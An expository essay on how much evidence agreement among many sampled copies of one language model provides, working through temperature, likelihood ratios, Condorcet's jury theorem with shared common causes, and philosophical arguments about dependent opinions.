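# How much evidence is agreement among copies of one language model?

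## What is being counted when a thousand copies of one model agree?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and anyone with access to one can run it as many times as they can pay for. Some people ask a model the same question many times and keep the most frequent answer, a method called self-consistency. Others have a panel of copies grade essays, or let hundreds of copies exchange messages to see whether the group settles on an opinion or a rule of conduct. These uses all produce a count, such as 970 out of 1,000 copies agreeing on an answer, and someone has to decide how much evidence that count provides. Such a majority among a thousand people would usually be meaningful evidence. But the copies share the same parameters and training, so they are prone to the same mistakes.

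### How a copy produces an answer

Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use. The prompt consists of the user's question and any instructions and earlier conversation. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains to non-technical readers how the program uses the weights to respond to the prompt. The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then uses the weights to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end.

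A copy is one running instance of this procedure, and all copies of a model have identical weights. Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as saying that every server loads the same model file and that the file never changes.

Chance enters when the program picks a token, and a setting called temperature controls how much it matters. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through an example with a vocabulary of three tokens. After "The dog chased", the model's raw scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". To turn these into probabilities, the program divides each score by the temperature, raises e to the result, and scales the three values so that they add up to one. At temperature 1 this gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. At temperature 0.5 it gives 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02, and at temperature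 2 it gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. (The paper prints slightly different figures for the last two temperatures, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "cat" approaches one, and at zero the program picks the highest-scoring token at every step.

A whole answer is a chain of such picks, and many chains lead to the same answer. "Paris", "It's Paris" and three paragraphs of reasoning that finish with Paris all count as one answer. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that lead to it. For a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings, these probabilities make up the answer distribution, and the most probable answer is called the modal answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyses repeated sampling in these terms. Each copy given the prompt draws one sample from the same answer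 distribution, like a thousand people each rolling the same loaded die.

### A thousand copies at two temperatures

At temperature zero, sampling should involve no randomness, so copies given the same prompt should produce the same text. In practice they come close. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", which are both true. He traced the differences to rounding. A server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes how the last digits are rounded. After he replaced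 the routines that depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Rounding of this kind rarely changes an answer that the model strongly favours. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the noise on several types of chip and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and considerable between 0.2 and 0.8. So a thousand votes at temperature zero are, to a good approximation, one calculation repeated a thousand times, and the other 999 can be predicted from the first.

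Models ordinarily run at higher temperatures, where their texts do vary. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the share of distinct outputs on exact repeats at temperature zero was about 0.24 for one small model and 0.09 for another, while at temperature 0.7 almost every run produced new wording. But variation in wording is a poor guide to how much the answers vary. Bay and Yearick examined a log in which a very small model had attempted each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times at temperature 0.8. On the median problem, its final answers were about as spread out as if it had been choosing among thirteen equally likely ones. That model got only around a quarter of its attempts right, and answers should be far more concentrated on questions a model finds easy. Users cannot always choose the temperature. OpenAI's GPT-5 had no such setting, according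 to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), yet in three runs of the same task it gave the same number of valid test cases for 33 of 43 requirements.

Suppose a prompt asks a yes-or-no question and the answer distribution puts 0.97 on yes. A thousand copies will return about 970 yeses, and only rarely fewer than 955 or more than 985, so the tally is an estimate of the 0.97. The copies differ in their answers only because of random sampling, and the thirty or so that answer no have no information that the others lack. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that lets the user fix the random seed of each request, so that the same prompt with the same seed gives the same text at any temperature.

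### Odds and the likelihood ratio

How much should such a tally move anyone's opinion about the question itself? The standard way to measure this works with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75%. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

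odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence, if true) / P(evidence, if false)

Suppose that in some field, a model answers yes to 80% of the questions whose correct answer is yes and to 20% of those whose correct answer is no. If one copy answers yes, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so someone who started at even odds should move to 4 to 1, an 80% probability that the correct answer is yes.

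Now suppose a second copy also answers yes. The likelihood ratio for its vote compares how probable that vote is, *given the first one*, if the claim is true and if it is false. At temperature zero the second copy answers yes whenever the first did, whether or not the claim is true, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many copies vote. Multiplying the odds by 4 for every vote would instead give more than a million to one after ten votes and a 603-digit number after a thousand, which is not credible from a model that errs one time in five.

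### Independence depends on what one holds fixed

Two events are independent if learning that one occurred doesn't change the probability of the other. Votes from competent voters are hardly ever independent in this sense, because they all tend to favor the correct answer. Multiplying likelihood ratios instead requires conditional independence, which means that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one vote doesn't help us predict another. Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century argument for trusting large majorities, relies on a similar assumption.

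Voters who have had no contact may still not be independent, though people often assume they are. Imagine two newspapers that report a minister's resignation. The editors have never spoken and do not read each other's pages, but both rely on the same news agency. Suppose the agency would send out the story with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.09 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 10. Each editor has room for half of what the agency sends, and the two choose separately. The chance that both print the story is then 0.9 × ¼ if it is true and 0.09 × ¼ if it is false. The quarters cancel, so the ratio is still 10, the same as for one newspaper. If each paper had sent its own equally reliable correspondent, with no source in common, the ratio would have been 100.

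The agency's report is a common cause, a factor that influences several votes at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives other examples, such as shared witnesses, a shared methodology, and noise or heat in the room where the voters deliberate. It also explains why such causes usually make voters right or wrong together. If one juror judged correctly, the evidence was probably not misleading, so the next juror probably judged correctly too.

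Copies of a model share weights and a prompt, much as the newspapers share an agency report. The random draw is separate for each copy, like each editor's decision about space, but it has no bearing on whether the minister resigned. The samples are therefore drawn independently but depend heavily on the same weights and prompt, and both effects show up in data. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Across questions, the errors of two draws from one model correlated at 0.906, where 1 is a perfect correlation. With the question and the run held fixed, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated, at between −0.010 and 0.032. With only the question held fixed, the correlation in one model was as high as 0.65 because some runs had used different versions of the prompt, so the prompt's wording was itself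 a common cause of error. Bay and Yearick found the same near-absence of dependence across five separate sessions on the same problems, with a model's success rate on a given problem barely changing between sessions.

Whether the copies are independent therefore depends on what we condition on. They are independent given the answer distribution, but not given only the truth of the claim, which is the condition that matters for multiplying odds about the claim.

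The choice of what to count as one observation can determine whether a result is statistically significant. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies panels of different models, which have less in common than copies of one model. In its example, a panel cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of texts. When each vote counted as a separate observation, the result was 2.03 standard errors from chance, just past the customary threshold of 1.96. Counting each pair as one observation put the same votes at 1.52, below the threshold.

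### Three hypotheses

When copies agree, an observer might want to conclude at least three things: that what they say is true, that the model is disposed to say it (its answer distribution favours that answer), or that the copies reached the answer by persuading or imitating one another. Any of these can easily be true without the others, and much confusion about agreement among copies seems to come from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

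Anthropic publishes a constitution, a document that describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. According to *Claude's Constitution*, a web summary of Anthropic's own findings, the company gave several models the full text and asked each of them 25 times whether it endorsed it. Claude Mythos Preview opened with a yes all 25 times. The smaller Sonnet 4.6 reached an explicit endorsement in 48% of its responses and Haiku 4.5 in 16%. Mythos Preview's 25 answers are informative about its disposition, because a model that said yes only four times in five would give 25 yeses in about one of every 260 such sets. They are much less informative about whether the document deserves endorsement, because a company that trains a model towards a document can expect the model to approve of it, even if the document is a worse one.

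Researchers at Anthropic use a distinction from statistics to divide a model's errors into bias, where it is wrong in the same way every time, and variance, where it is wrong in different ways on different tries. Agreement among copies shows that the variance is low, but it doesn't show how large the bias is, no matter how many copies agree. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) models each agent's error as having one part of its own and one part common to all agents that share a base model. In that model, adding agents averages away only the individual parts.

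We can use the thousand votes from earlier to put rough numbers on all three hypotheses. The copies answered in separate sessions, and 970 of them said yes.

Each vote is new evidence about the model's disposition, because the votes are independent given the answer distribution. Multiplying their likelihood ratios is therefore legitimate. The tally favours the hypothesis that a copy says yes with probability 0.97 over the hypothesis that it does so with probability 0.9 by a factor of about 7 quadrillion, even though the two hypotheses are not very different.

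As evidence about whether the claim is true, the whole tally is closer to a single observation. Its strength as evidence depends on how often the copies are this nearly unanimous when they are right and when they are wrong, which someone would have to measure on questions with known answers. Suppose a tally this lopsided for yes occurs on 60% of the questions whose correct answer is yes and on 12% of those whose correct answer is no. (These figures are invented, but they fit the model that errs one time in five.) The likelihood ratio is then 5. One copy's yes had a ratio of 4, so for an observer who started at even odds, the other 999 votes raise the probability that the claim is true from 80% to about 83%.

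The copies in this case had no contact, so interaction cannot explain their agreement, but an observer who had the tally and didn't know this could not rule it out. On the same invented figures, with the model treating yes and no alike, copies that answer alone are this close to unanimous on 72% of questions. If copies that could read each other's answers were this close on 90%, the tally would favour contact by a ratio of 0.9 / 0.72, or 1.25, which is very weak evidence. The observer would also learn less about the model's disposition. The votes would still show what copies say in the setting they were in, but no longer the model prior, which is what a copy would say before it hears from any other agent. To tell whether a group reached its consensus through contact or began with it, the observer would need answers from before the contact started.

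## What does Condorcet's jury theorem say once the voters share a cause?

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, is still the main mathematical argument for trusting a large majority over a small group or a single expert. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, trace self-consistency and panels of AI judges back to the same logic. But the theorem assumes that votes are independent, and copies of one model clearly violate that assumption. Later authors have worked out which parts of the theorem hold without it.

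### Condorcet's theorem

A group decides by majority between two options, exactly one of which is correct. In its usual modern form, the theorem makes two assumptions about the voters. They are competent, meaning that each picks the correct option with the same probability p, which is greater than ½. And their votes are conditionally independent given which option is correct. If the number of voters n is odd, so that there are no ties, the probability that the majority is right is

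P(majority right) = Σ C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), summed over every h greater than n/2

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose which h voters are right. This probability rises with n and approaches 1.

List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated how fast the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters. With a competence of 0.6, the majority is right 75% of the time among 11 voters, 98% among 101, and almost always with 301 or more. With a competence of 0.51, accuracy rises much more slowly, reaching 58% among 101 voters and about 74% among 1,001. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) put the figure for 100,000 such voters at 0.99999999987, or about one mistake in eight billion decisions. They take this as a reason to distrust the theorem's assumptions, since it would make any modern electorate almost infallible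 on yes-or-no questions.

The probability that the majority is right approaches 1 because of the law of large numbers. The share of correct votes is p on average, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks as the group grows. The majority is wrong only if the share falls short of p by at least p − ½. For 1,001 voters with a competence of 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.015 and the required shortfall is 0.1, more than six standard deviations. With a competence of 0.51, the standard deviation is about the same, but a shortfall of 0.01 is enough, and that happens about a quarter of the time. For any fixed p above ½, the required shortfall stays the same as the group grows, while the standard deviation goes to zero. Chebyshev's inequality implies that the probability of a wrong majority is at most p(1 − p) / (n(p − ½)²).

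Two extra voters can change the outcome only if the existing majority rests on a single vote and both of them vote against it. They correct a wrong majority with a probability proportional to (1 − p)p² and overturn a right one with a probability proportional to p(1 − p)². When p exceeds ½, a correction is more likely, so adding two voters helps at every group size. When p is below ½, overturning a right majority is more likely, and the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

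### What each vote of margin is worth

The formula above gives the probability of a correct majority before anyone has counted the votes. Once the tally is known, the probability that this particular majority is right can be quite different. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, 14 independent advisers are each right with probability 0.7. Their majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6.

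Condorcet had a formula for this second question too, and List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, generalised it. A vote for a claim multiplies its odds by p/(1 − p), and a vote against divides them by the same factor. Opposing votes therefore cancel, and only the margin m, the majority minus the minority, has any effect:

odds after the votes = odds before × (p/(1 − p))^m

List compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. The margins are 12 and 14, so the narrow majority in the large jury is the stronger evidence. With a competence of 0.6, the unanimous dozen multiply the odds by about 130 and the divided thousand by about 292. (A thousand independent voters of that competence would hardly ever split so evenly, and anyone who saw this tally should sooner doubt the assumptions than use the 292.)

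Condorcet's formula left out the odds of guilt before the vote, which amounts to assuming they are even. List added them. If only one in a thousand people in the defendant's position is guilty, the 12–0 verdict raises the probability of guilt to about 11%.

The cancellation also requires voters to be equally good at recognising both options. Suppose jurors vote guilty 60% of the time when the defendant is guilty and innocent 80% of the time when the defendant is innocent. A guilty vote then multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and an innocent vote multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = ½. Together, one vote of each kind multiplies the odds by 1.5, so an even split is evidence of guilt. The same would apply to a language model that is reluctant to say yes.

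### Voters who never meet can still err together

A secret ballot can keep voters from influencing one another, which makes their votes causally independent. But they can still be right or wrong together, like the two newspapers that relied on one agency.

Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. It keeps the advisers apart so they can't influence each other. But they all read the same statistics, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and use the same theories, which underestimate how closely the prices of certain credit derivatives move together. If we know that a recession is coming and learn that the first ten advisers failed to predict it, we should expect the eleventh to fail too.

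According to a principle that goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, when things that don't affect one another are correlated, the correlation comes from common causes and disappears once we hold those causes fixed. So the advisers' votes are independent given the statistics, the theories and everything else that reached more than one of them. But they don't meet the condition of Condorcet's theorem, which requires votes to be independent given only the fact of the recession.

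### A jury with one body of evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, built this into the theorem. They compare two causal networks, in which an arrow means that one thing directly influences another:

Condorcet: truth → each vote

Dietrich and List: truth → shared evidence → each vote

Condorcet's network fits a case where each juror brings a separate piece of evidence. In a real trial, all the jurors hear the same witnesses, and the rules of evidence forbid them to use anything else. Adding jurors then only adds interpretations of the same evidence.

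In both networks, once we know the direct causes of something, nothing else except its effects helps us predict it. In Condorcet's network, this means that the votes are independent of each other given the truth, as he assumed. In the network with shared evidence, it means that, given the evidence, the votes are independent of both each other and the truth.

Dietrich and List then redefine competence in terms of an ideal observer, who doesn't know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as anyone could. The evidence is misleading if even this observer would get the case wrong, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime. A competent juror has a probability p greater than ½ of voting as the ideal observer would. This probability can vary with the evidence, and might be 0.95 in a clear case and 0.55 in a confusing one, but the formulas are simplest if it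 is constant.

Write a₁ for the probability that the evidence points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and a₀ for the probability that it points to innocence if the defendant is innocent. If the defendant is guilty, the probability of exactly v guilty votes among n jurors is

P(v votes) = a₁ × C(n, v) p^v (1 − p)^(n − v) + (1 − a₁) × C(n, v) p^(n − v) (1 − p)^v

The part that begins with a₁ covers trials where the evidence is sound and each juror votes guilty with probability p. The rest covers trials where the evidence is misleading and each juror votes guilty with probability 1 − p. Each part is a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of one biased coin. The result is a mixture of the two because the state of the evidence sets the same probability for every juror in a trial.

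As the jury grows, the probability that its majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 1, again by the law of large numbers. The probability that the majority is *right* therefore approaches a₁ for guilty defendants and a₀ for innocent ones. Adding jurors averages out mistakes in reading the evidence but can't correct flaws in the evidence itself. In earlier models of dependent voters, such as those in which some jurors follow a leader, the probability of a correct majority mostly still approached Condorcet's limit of 1 as long as the correlation was not too strong, and the dependence changed only how quickly it did so.

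The evidence also limits what a verdict can prove. However large the jury, a unanimous guilty vote multiplies the odds of guilt by no more than a₁/(1 − a₀), the likelihood ratio of the evidence. In a large jury, a guilty share close to p has the same effect as unanimity. Suppose the evidence points to guilt for 90% of guilty defendants and 10% of innocent ones. The vote then multiplies the odds by at most 9, which raises the probability of guilt from 50% to at most 90%. If a court requires 95% for a conviction, even ten million unanimous jurors, the number Dietrich and List mention, would not be enough.

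### A thousand copies of one model

The network with shared evidence also describes copies of a language model if we replace the evidence with the weights and the prompt. Human jurors have private influences, such as a bad night's sleep or a lapse of attention, but the only private influence on copies that see just the prompt is the random sampling of their answers.

In some ways copies fit the model better than jurors do. Jurors' votes are independent given the evidence only if the description of the evidence includes every common influence, even the temperature of the courtroom. Sasahara and colleagues point out that copies' answers are exactly independent given the answer distribution, as long as the prompt, the model version and the conditions of use stay the same. Copies are also exactly equal in competence, which is only a simplifying assumption for jurors. A copy without tools has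 no access to the truth except through its weights and prompt, whereas a juror may have heard something outside the courtroom.

Suppose, then, that on some class of yes-or-no questions the weights and prompt point to the correct answer with probability 0.8, whether that answer is yes or no. Each copy follows them with probability 0.9. A copy can be right by following them when they point the right way or by departing from them when they don't, so it is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The likelihood ratio of a single yes is 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85. If k copies all say yes, the ratio is

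(0.8 × 0.9^k + 0.2 × 0.1^k) / (0.2 × 0.9^k + 0.8 × 0.1^k)

The table compares this with voters who are also right 74% of the time but are independent given the truth. The percentages are for an observer who starts at even odds.

| Agreeing votes | Likelihood ratio, copies | Probability | Likelihood ratio, independent voters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 | 74.0% | 2.85 | 74.0% |
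| 2 | 3.82 | 79.3% | 8.10 | 89.0% |
| 3 | 3.98 | 79.9% | 23.1 | 95.8% |
| 10 | 4.00 | 80.0% | about 35,000 | 99.997% |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 80.0% | a 455-digit number | practically 100% |

The second copy multiplies the odds by 1.34, the third by 1.04, and the remaining 997 together by 1.005. After one vote, the copy may have departed from the answer that the weights and prompt favour. A second vote removes most of that doubt, and a third nearly all of it. The remaining doubt is whether the weights and prompt favour the right answer, and the votes give no information about that. The ratio can therefore never exceed 0.8/0.2 = 4. An observer who starts at odds of 1 to 9 that the claim is true ends at 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%, after a thousand unanimous copies.

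A unanimous vote among a thousand voters would be extremely unlikely in either group, but more typical tallies show the same contrast. If the copies vote 900 to 100, the likelihood ratio is still 4. If the independent voters split 740 to 260, a margin of 480, the likelihood ratio is a 219-digit number.

Over many questions, both groups average 740 correct votes in a thousand. The independent voters get close to 740 on nearly every question, while the copies get about 900 on four questions out of five and about 100 on the rest. As Sasahara and colleagues observe of split votes in general, a tally of 900 to 100 looks the same whether the majority is right or wrong, so the size of the majority can't show which questions the copies got wrong.

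### Independence or competence, but rarely both

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a conditional jury theorem that replaces Condorcet's assumption that votes are independent given the truth. It assumes instead that they are independent given some chosen set of facts. If each voter is also right with the same probability above ½ *whatever those facts turn out to be*, the majority of a large enough group is again almost certainly right.

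Dietrich (2008) explains in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* why this rarely helps. To make the votes independent, we have to hold all their common causes fixed, including, say, a witness who lies convincingly. But given that witness, the jurors are more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence assumption fails. If we hold only the truth fixed, competence becomes plausible again, because convincing liars are rare. But then whether such a witness appears can vary from trial to trial, so the votes are no longer independent. An argument for Condorcet's conclusion can look sound if we consider one particular trial when defending independence and trials in general when defending competence.

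An observer also can't check whether the voters are competent in the case at hand, because telling whether the evidence is misleading requires already knowing the truth. If the evidence strongly suggests guilt, the observer may expect nearly everyone to vote guilty, but can conclude only that competence in this case is close to 1 or close to 0. Similarly, the model that answers yes 97% of the time has a competence of either 0.97 or 0.03 on that question. Another thousand samples would make both estimates more precise but wouldn't show which one is correct.

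Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution is to keep independence given all the common causes and ask for less competence. Voters may do badly on some problems, provided that they do well at least as often. More exactly, a competence of 0.6 must be at least as frequent as one of 0.4, a competence of 0.9 at least as frequent as one of 0.1, and so on for every such pair. Under this competence-sensitive jury theorem, larger groups are still at least as reliable as smaller ones, but the probability of a correct majority approaches

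P(competence above ½) + ½ × P(competence exactly ½)

If 80% of problems are easy, meaning each adviser is more likely to be right than wrong, and the rest are difficult, the majority's accuracy approaches 0.8 as advisers are added. The copies in the example fit this case because each has a 0.9 chance of being right on 80% of questions and a 0.1 chance on the other 20%.

Good average accuracy is not enough for the theorem. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe voters who are right with probability 0.99 on the easy half of all problems and 0.49 on the difficult half. These voters too are right 74% of the time on average. But the majority in a large group of them gets every easy problem right and every difficult one wrong, so it is right only half the time. The next table compares them with the two earlier groups and gives the probability that a majority is right.

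| Voters who are each right 74% of the time | 1 voter | 3 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent given the truth | 74% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Common cause right 80% of the time, followed 90% of the time | 74% | 78% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Competence of 0.99 on half of problems, 0.49 on the rest | 74% | 74% | 71% | 63% | 50% |

The accuracy of one copy therefore doesn't determine the accuracy of a crowd of copies. The crowd's accuracy depends on the share of questions on which a copy is more likely to be right than wrong, which someone has to measure on questions with known answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that education and deliberation matter more to a democracy than Condorcet's theorem implied, because they can turn difficult problems into easy ones. Better weights or a better prompt can do the same for copies of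 a model.

### Where copies strain the model

Dietrich and List assume that jurors usually read the evidence as an ideal observer would, whatever the evidence is. Under this assumption, if a very large jury gets a case wrong, the evidence must have been misleading. A language model may not meet this assumption. It can have a clear contract in its prompt and still misread the same clause in most of its answers, because the copies all read it with the same weights. Most copies will then agree on the misreading.

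The proof still holds if we replace the ideal observer's vote with the model's modal answer. It requires only that each copy give the modal answer with a probability above ½, which is true by definition on a yes-or-no question unless the two answers are exactly tied. But the ceiling, 0.8 in the example, then becomes the share of questions on which the modal answer is correct, which may be well below what a careful reader could achieve with the same material.

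That share also depends on which questions we count. A finished model's weights are fixed, so a probability of 0.8 has to describe how often the model is right across a class of questions, and a model that reaches 0.8 on medical questions in general may do much worse on rare diseases. Dietrich argues that people are unlikely to be wrong more often than right across a natural class of problems, because anyone who noticed this could reverse every judgment. Copies of a model could do this only after someone had marked their answers.

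List and Goodin proved that when a question has more than two possible answers and the group adopts the most frequent one, independent voters only need to be more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option. For example, if each voter chooses the correct option out of five with probability 0.35 and the most popular wrong one with probability 0.2, a group of 101 voters gets the right answer 97% of the time, although most of them are wrong. Similarly, with enough samples, self-consistency returns the model's most probable answer, which can be correct even if most copies are wrong. If the most probable answer is wrong, more samples only make it more certain to win.

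The results can also cover forecasts. Next year's recession cannot have influenced a model's weights that are already fixed, but the evidence voters share can be a cause of the truth instead of an effect of it. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine people in London who judge whether the streets of Windsor are wet by looking at their own weather. The weather over the region affects both their answers and the streets. The results require only that the common cause correlates with the truth and that the votes are independent given that cause.

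Copies that can search the web or run experiments are a more serious departure, because they can collect evidence that the others don't have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, very large groups might be infallible perhaps only when they have unlimited new evidence, as when each doctor runs a separate test on the same patient. Even then, something about the patient's body could spoil all the tests at once. Copies that run their own searches also use the same weights to choose search terms and interpret the results.

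Finally, the example assumes that every copy follows the weights and prompt with probability 0.9 on every question, so a 97% majority would be no stronger evidence than a 90% one. Real models give their most common answer with high probability on some questions and a much lower one on others. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a version of their theorem that covers this case, in which an observer cannot tell the voters apart. Bruno de Finetti showed that an unlimited supply of such voters behaves as if chance first picked a number α for the question and each voter were then independently right with probability α. For human voters α is somewhat abstract, but for copies of a model it is the probability of the correct answer in the model's answer distribution. A large enough tally reveals that distribution. The likelihood ratio then settles at how often the model has that distribution when the claim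 is true, divided by how often it has it when the claim is false. For the earlier tally of 970 yeses, this ratio was about 5. It can be higher or lower for other tallies, but once the answer distribution is known, more copies do not change it.

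## Does an opinion add anything if it could have been predicted?

Philosophers also debate agreement among people whose opinions depend on one another. They ask what an outsider who can't judge a claim directly should think on learning that one more person believes it. A jury theorem gives the accuracy of a whole group, but this question is about what the next opinion adds to the ones already heard, such as a thousandth copy's answer after the first 999.

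### A guru and his followers

In 2001, Alvin Goldman asked how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it makes sense to side with the larger group. One of his examples is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate, set out his argument. Write X for the guru's belief in a claim and Y for a follower's belief in it. Once the novice has adjusted the odds of the claim for the guru's belief, the follower's agreement multiplies them again by

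P(Y, given X, if true) / P(Y, given X, if false)

A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the claim is true or false. The probability of agreement is 1 in both cases, as it was for a second copy at temperature zero, so agreement from any number of blind followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's opinion.

The same is true of less obedient followers. If a follower agrees with the guru 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, the ratio is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A follower's agreement is evidence only if it is more likely when the guru is right than when he is wrong, perhaps because the follower has made his own observations or looked for flaws in the guru's reasons.

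The philosophers Elga and Kelly both accept some version of this principle, though they disagree about whether people should become less confident when an equally able person disagrees with them. Elga argues for giving ground on most matters, while Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, is more sympathetic to standing firm. Elga thinks it "completely uncontroversial" that a further opinion should move us only to the extent that we count it as independent of those we have already considered. Kelly agrees that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". In his example, the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger today if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high in recent decades. Someone paying to run more copies of a model can increase the number that agree on an answer, and that reason is equally irrelevant.

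### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of going by how many people hold a view. His objection, as Alves and Posselt report it, is that a follower's trust can be informative. Some people can't forecast the weather but are good at telling which forecasters to believe, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise. If they all rely on one forecaster, that is a reason to think her forecasts are good.

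Suppose half of all forecasters are right 90% of the time and the other half are right 50% of the time. A novice who hears a yes-or-no forecast from one of them, without knowing which kind, should be 70% confident in it. The novice's neighbour knows no meteorology but trusts nine out of ten good forecasters and only one in ten bad ones. If the neighbour accepts the forecast, the probability that the forecaster is good rises from 50% to 90%, and the probability that the forecast is right rises from 70% to 86%.

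Goldman's formula gives the same 86%. The neighbour is more likely to accept a forecast when it is right than when it is wrong, because right forecasts come more often from good forecasters. Coady's example therefore shows that someone who simply repeats an expert's view may still be discriminating in this sense, but it doesn't refute the algebra.

In a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, Alexandra (2014) finds the argument persuasive for climate scientists, who can judge one another's competence even if most of them rely on the work of a few colleagues. Alexandra is less convinced when Coady extends it to rumours. Coady argues that a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because people tend to pass on only what they find plausible. But people who share false beliefs will find the same false claims plausible. In medieval Europe, the lie that Jews murdered Christian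 children spread easily among people who already hated Jews, and its popularity was no evidence for it. Workplace rumours, by contrast, are often accurate, and Alexandra suggests this is partly because some people who hear them have relevant information of their own.

A copy that reads another copy's answer and endorses it resembles someone who believes a rumour because they share the false beliefs of the person who told them. The weights that led the first copy to a wrong answer are likely to make the second copy accept it. If the second copy has a document that the first lacked, it is more like a colleague who can check the rumour.

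### Must a follower think for himself?

Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that no account of dependence makes the principle true. Opinions that depend only partly on a shared source can clearly add something. Alves and Posselt give the example of two experts who separately read the same new book and accept its conclusion. Each has judged the book with their own expertise, so a novice has more reason to believe the conclusion after hearing from both. Lackey therefore focuses on opinions that depend completely on another person's.

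*Belief Dependence*, Barnett's 2019 reply to Lackey, explains her argument with a story about cheating in a logic exam. You can't solve a problem, so you look at the papers of three classmates who are equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad both have another, but you saw Chad copy Beth. Does Chad's paper give you any reason to prefer Beth's answer to Anna's?

According to Lackey, whether Chad's answer adds anything depends on how he copied Beth's. If he relied on her *autonomously*, he considered whether she was reliable, watched for reasons to doubt her and compared her answer with what he already believed. His answer then adds something, because hers survived his scrutiny. If he relied on her *non-autonomously*, he would have copied anything she wrote, however absurd, and his answer adds nothing. But he was then also irrational, so he wasn't Beth's epistemic peer,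 someone with equal evidence and an equal ability to assess it. The principle Lackey attacks is about peers, so this case doesn't support it. She thinks we can explain what Chad's answer is worth in both cases without appealing to dependence.

Barnett replies that "peers" can mean people who are equally likely to form rational beliefs, as Lackey uses the word, or people who are equally likely to form accurate ones, as Elga uses it. If Chad copies all of Beth's answers, he is exactly as accurate as she is, but his answers add nothing to hers. Anyone who defines peers by accuracy has to appeal to Chad's dependence on Beth to explain why.

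Lackey's explanation is harder to apply to copies of a model. They have identical weights, so if the second copy adds nothing to the first, the reason can't be that it is less rational. If no copy is rational, because a language model doesn't really assess anything, then Lackey's reasoning would suggest that even the first copy's answer has little value. But we can measure how often a copy is right, and an answer from a copy that is right 80% of the time is evidence whether or not we call the copy rational.

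### A million people with one method

Barnett's main counterexample avoids the question of rationality. Dawn uses method A, which tells the sex of a chicken from the way it moves its head. Millions of other people use method B, which relies on the way it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, everyone has equally good evidence for their own method, and nobody ever misapplies one. When a chicken walks past, Dawn judges it female and the millions judge it male.

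Barnett argues that you should be undecided. One of the methods is wrong about this chicken. Some chickens are misjudged only by method A and others only by method B, and the two groups must be equally large, since otherwise one method would be more reliable than the other. You can't tell which group this chicken belongs to. Barnett's point doesn't depend on Dawn, so it holds even if, as a critic might object, she and the others have different evidence and so aren't peers. If one user of method B says the chicken is male, you should be 90% confident that it is, and you should be no more confident if millions of them say so.

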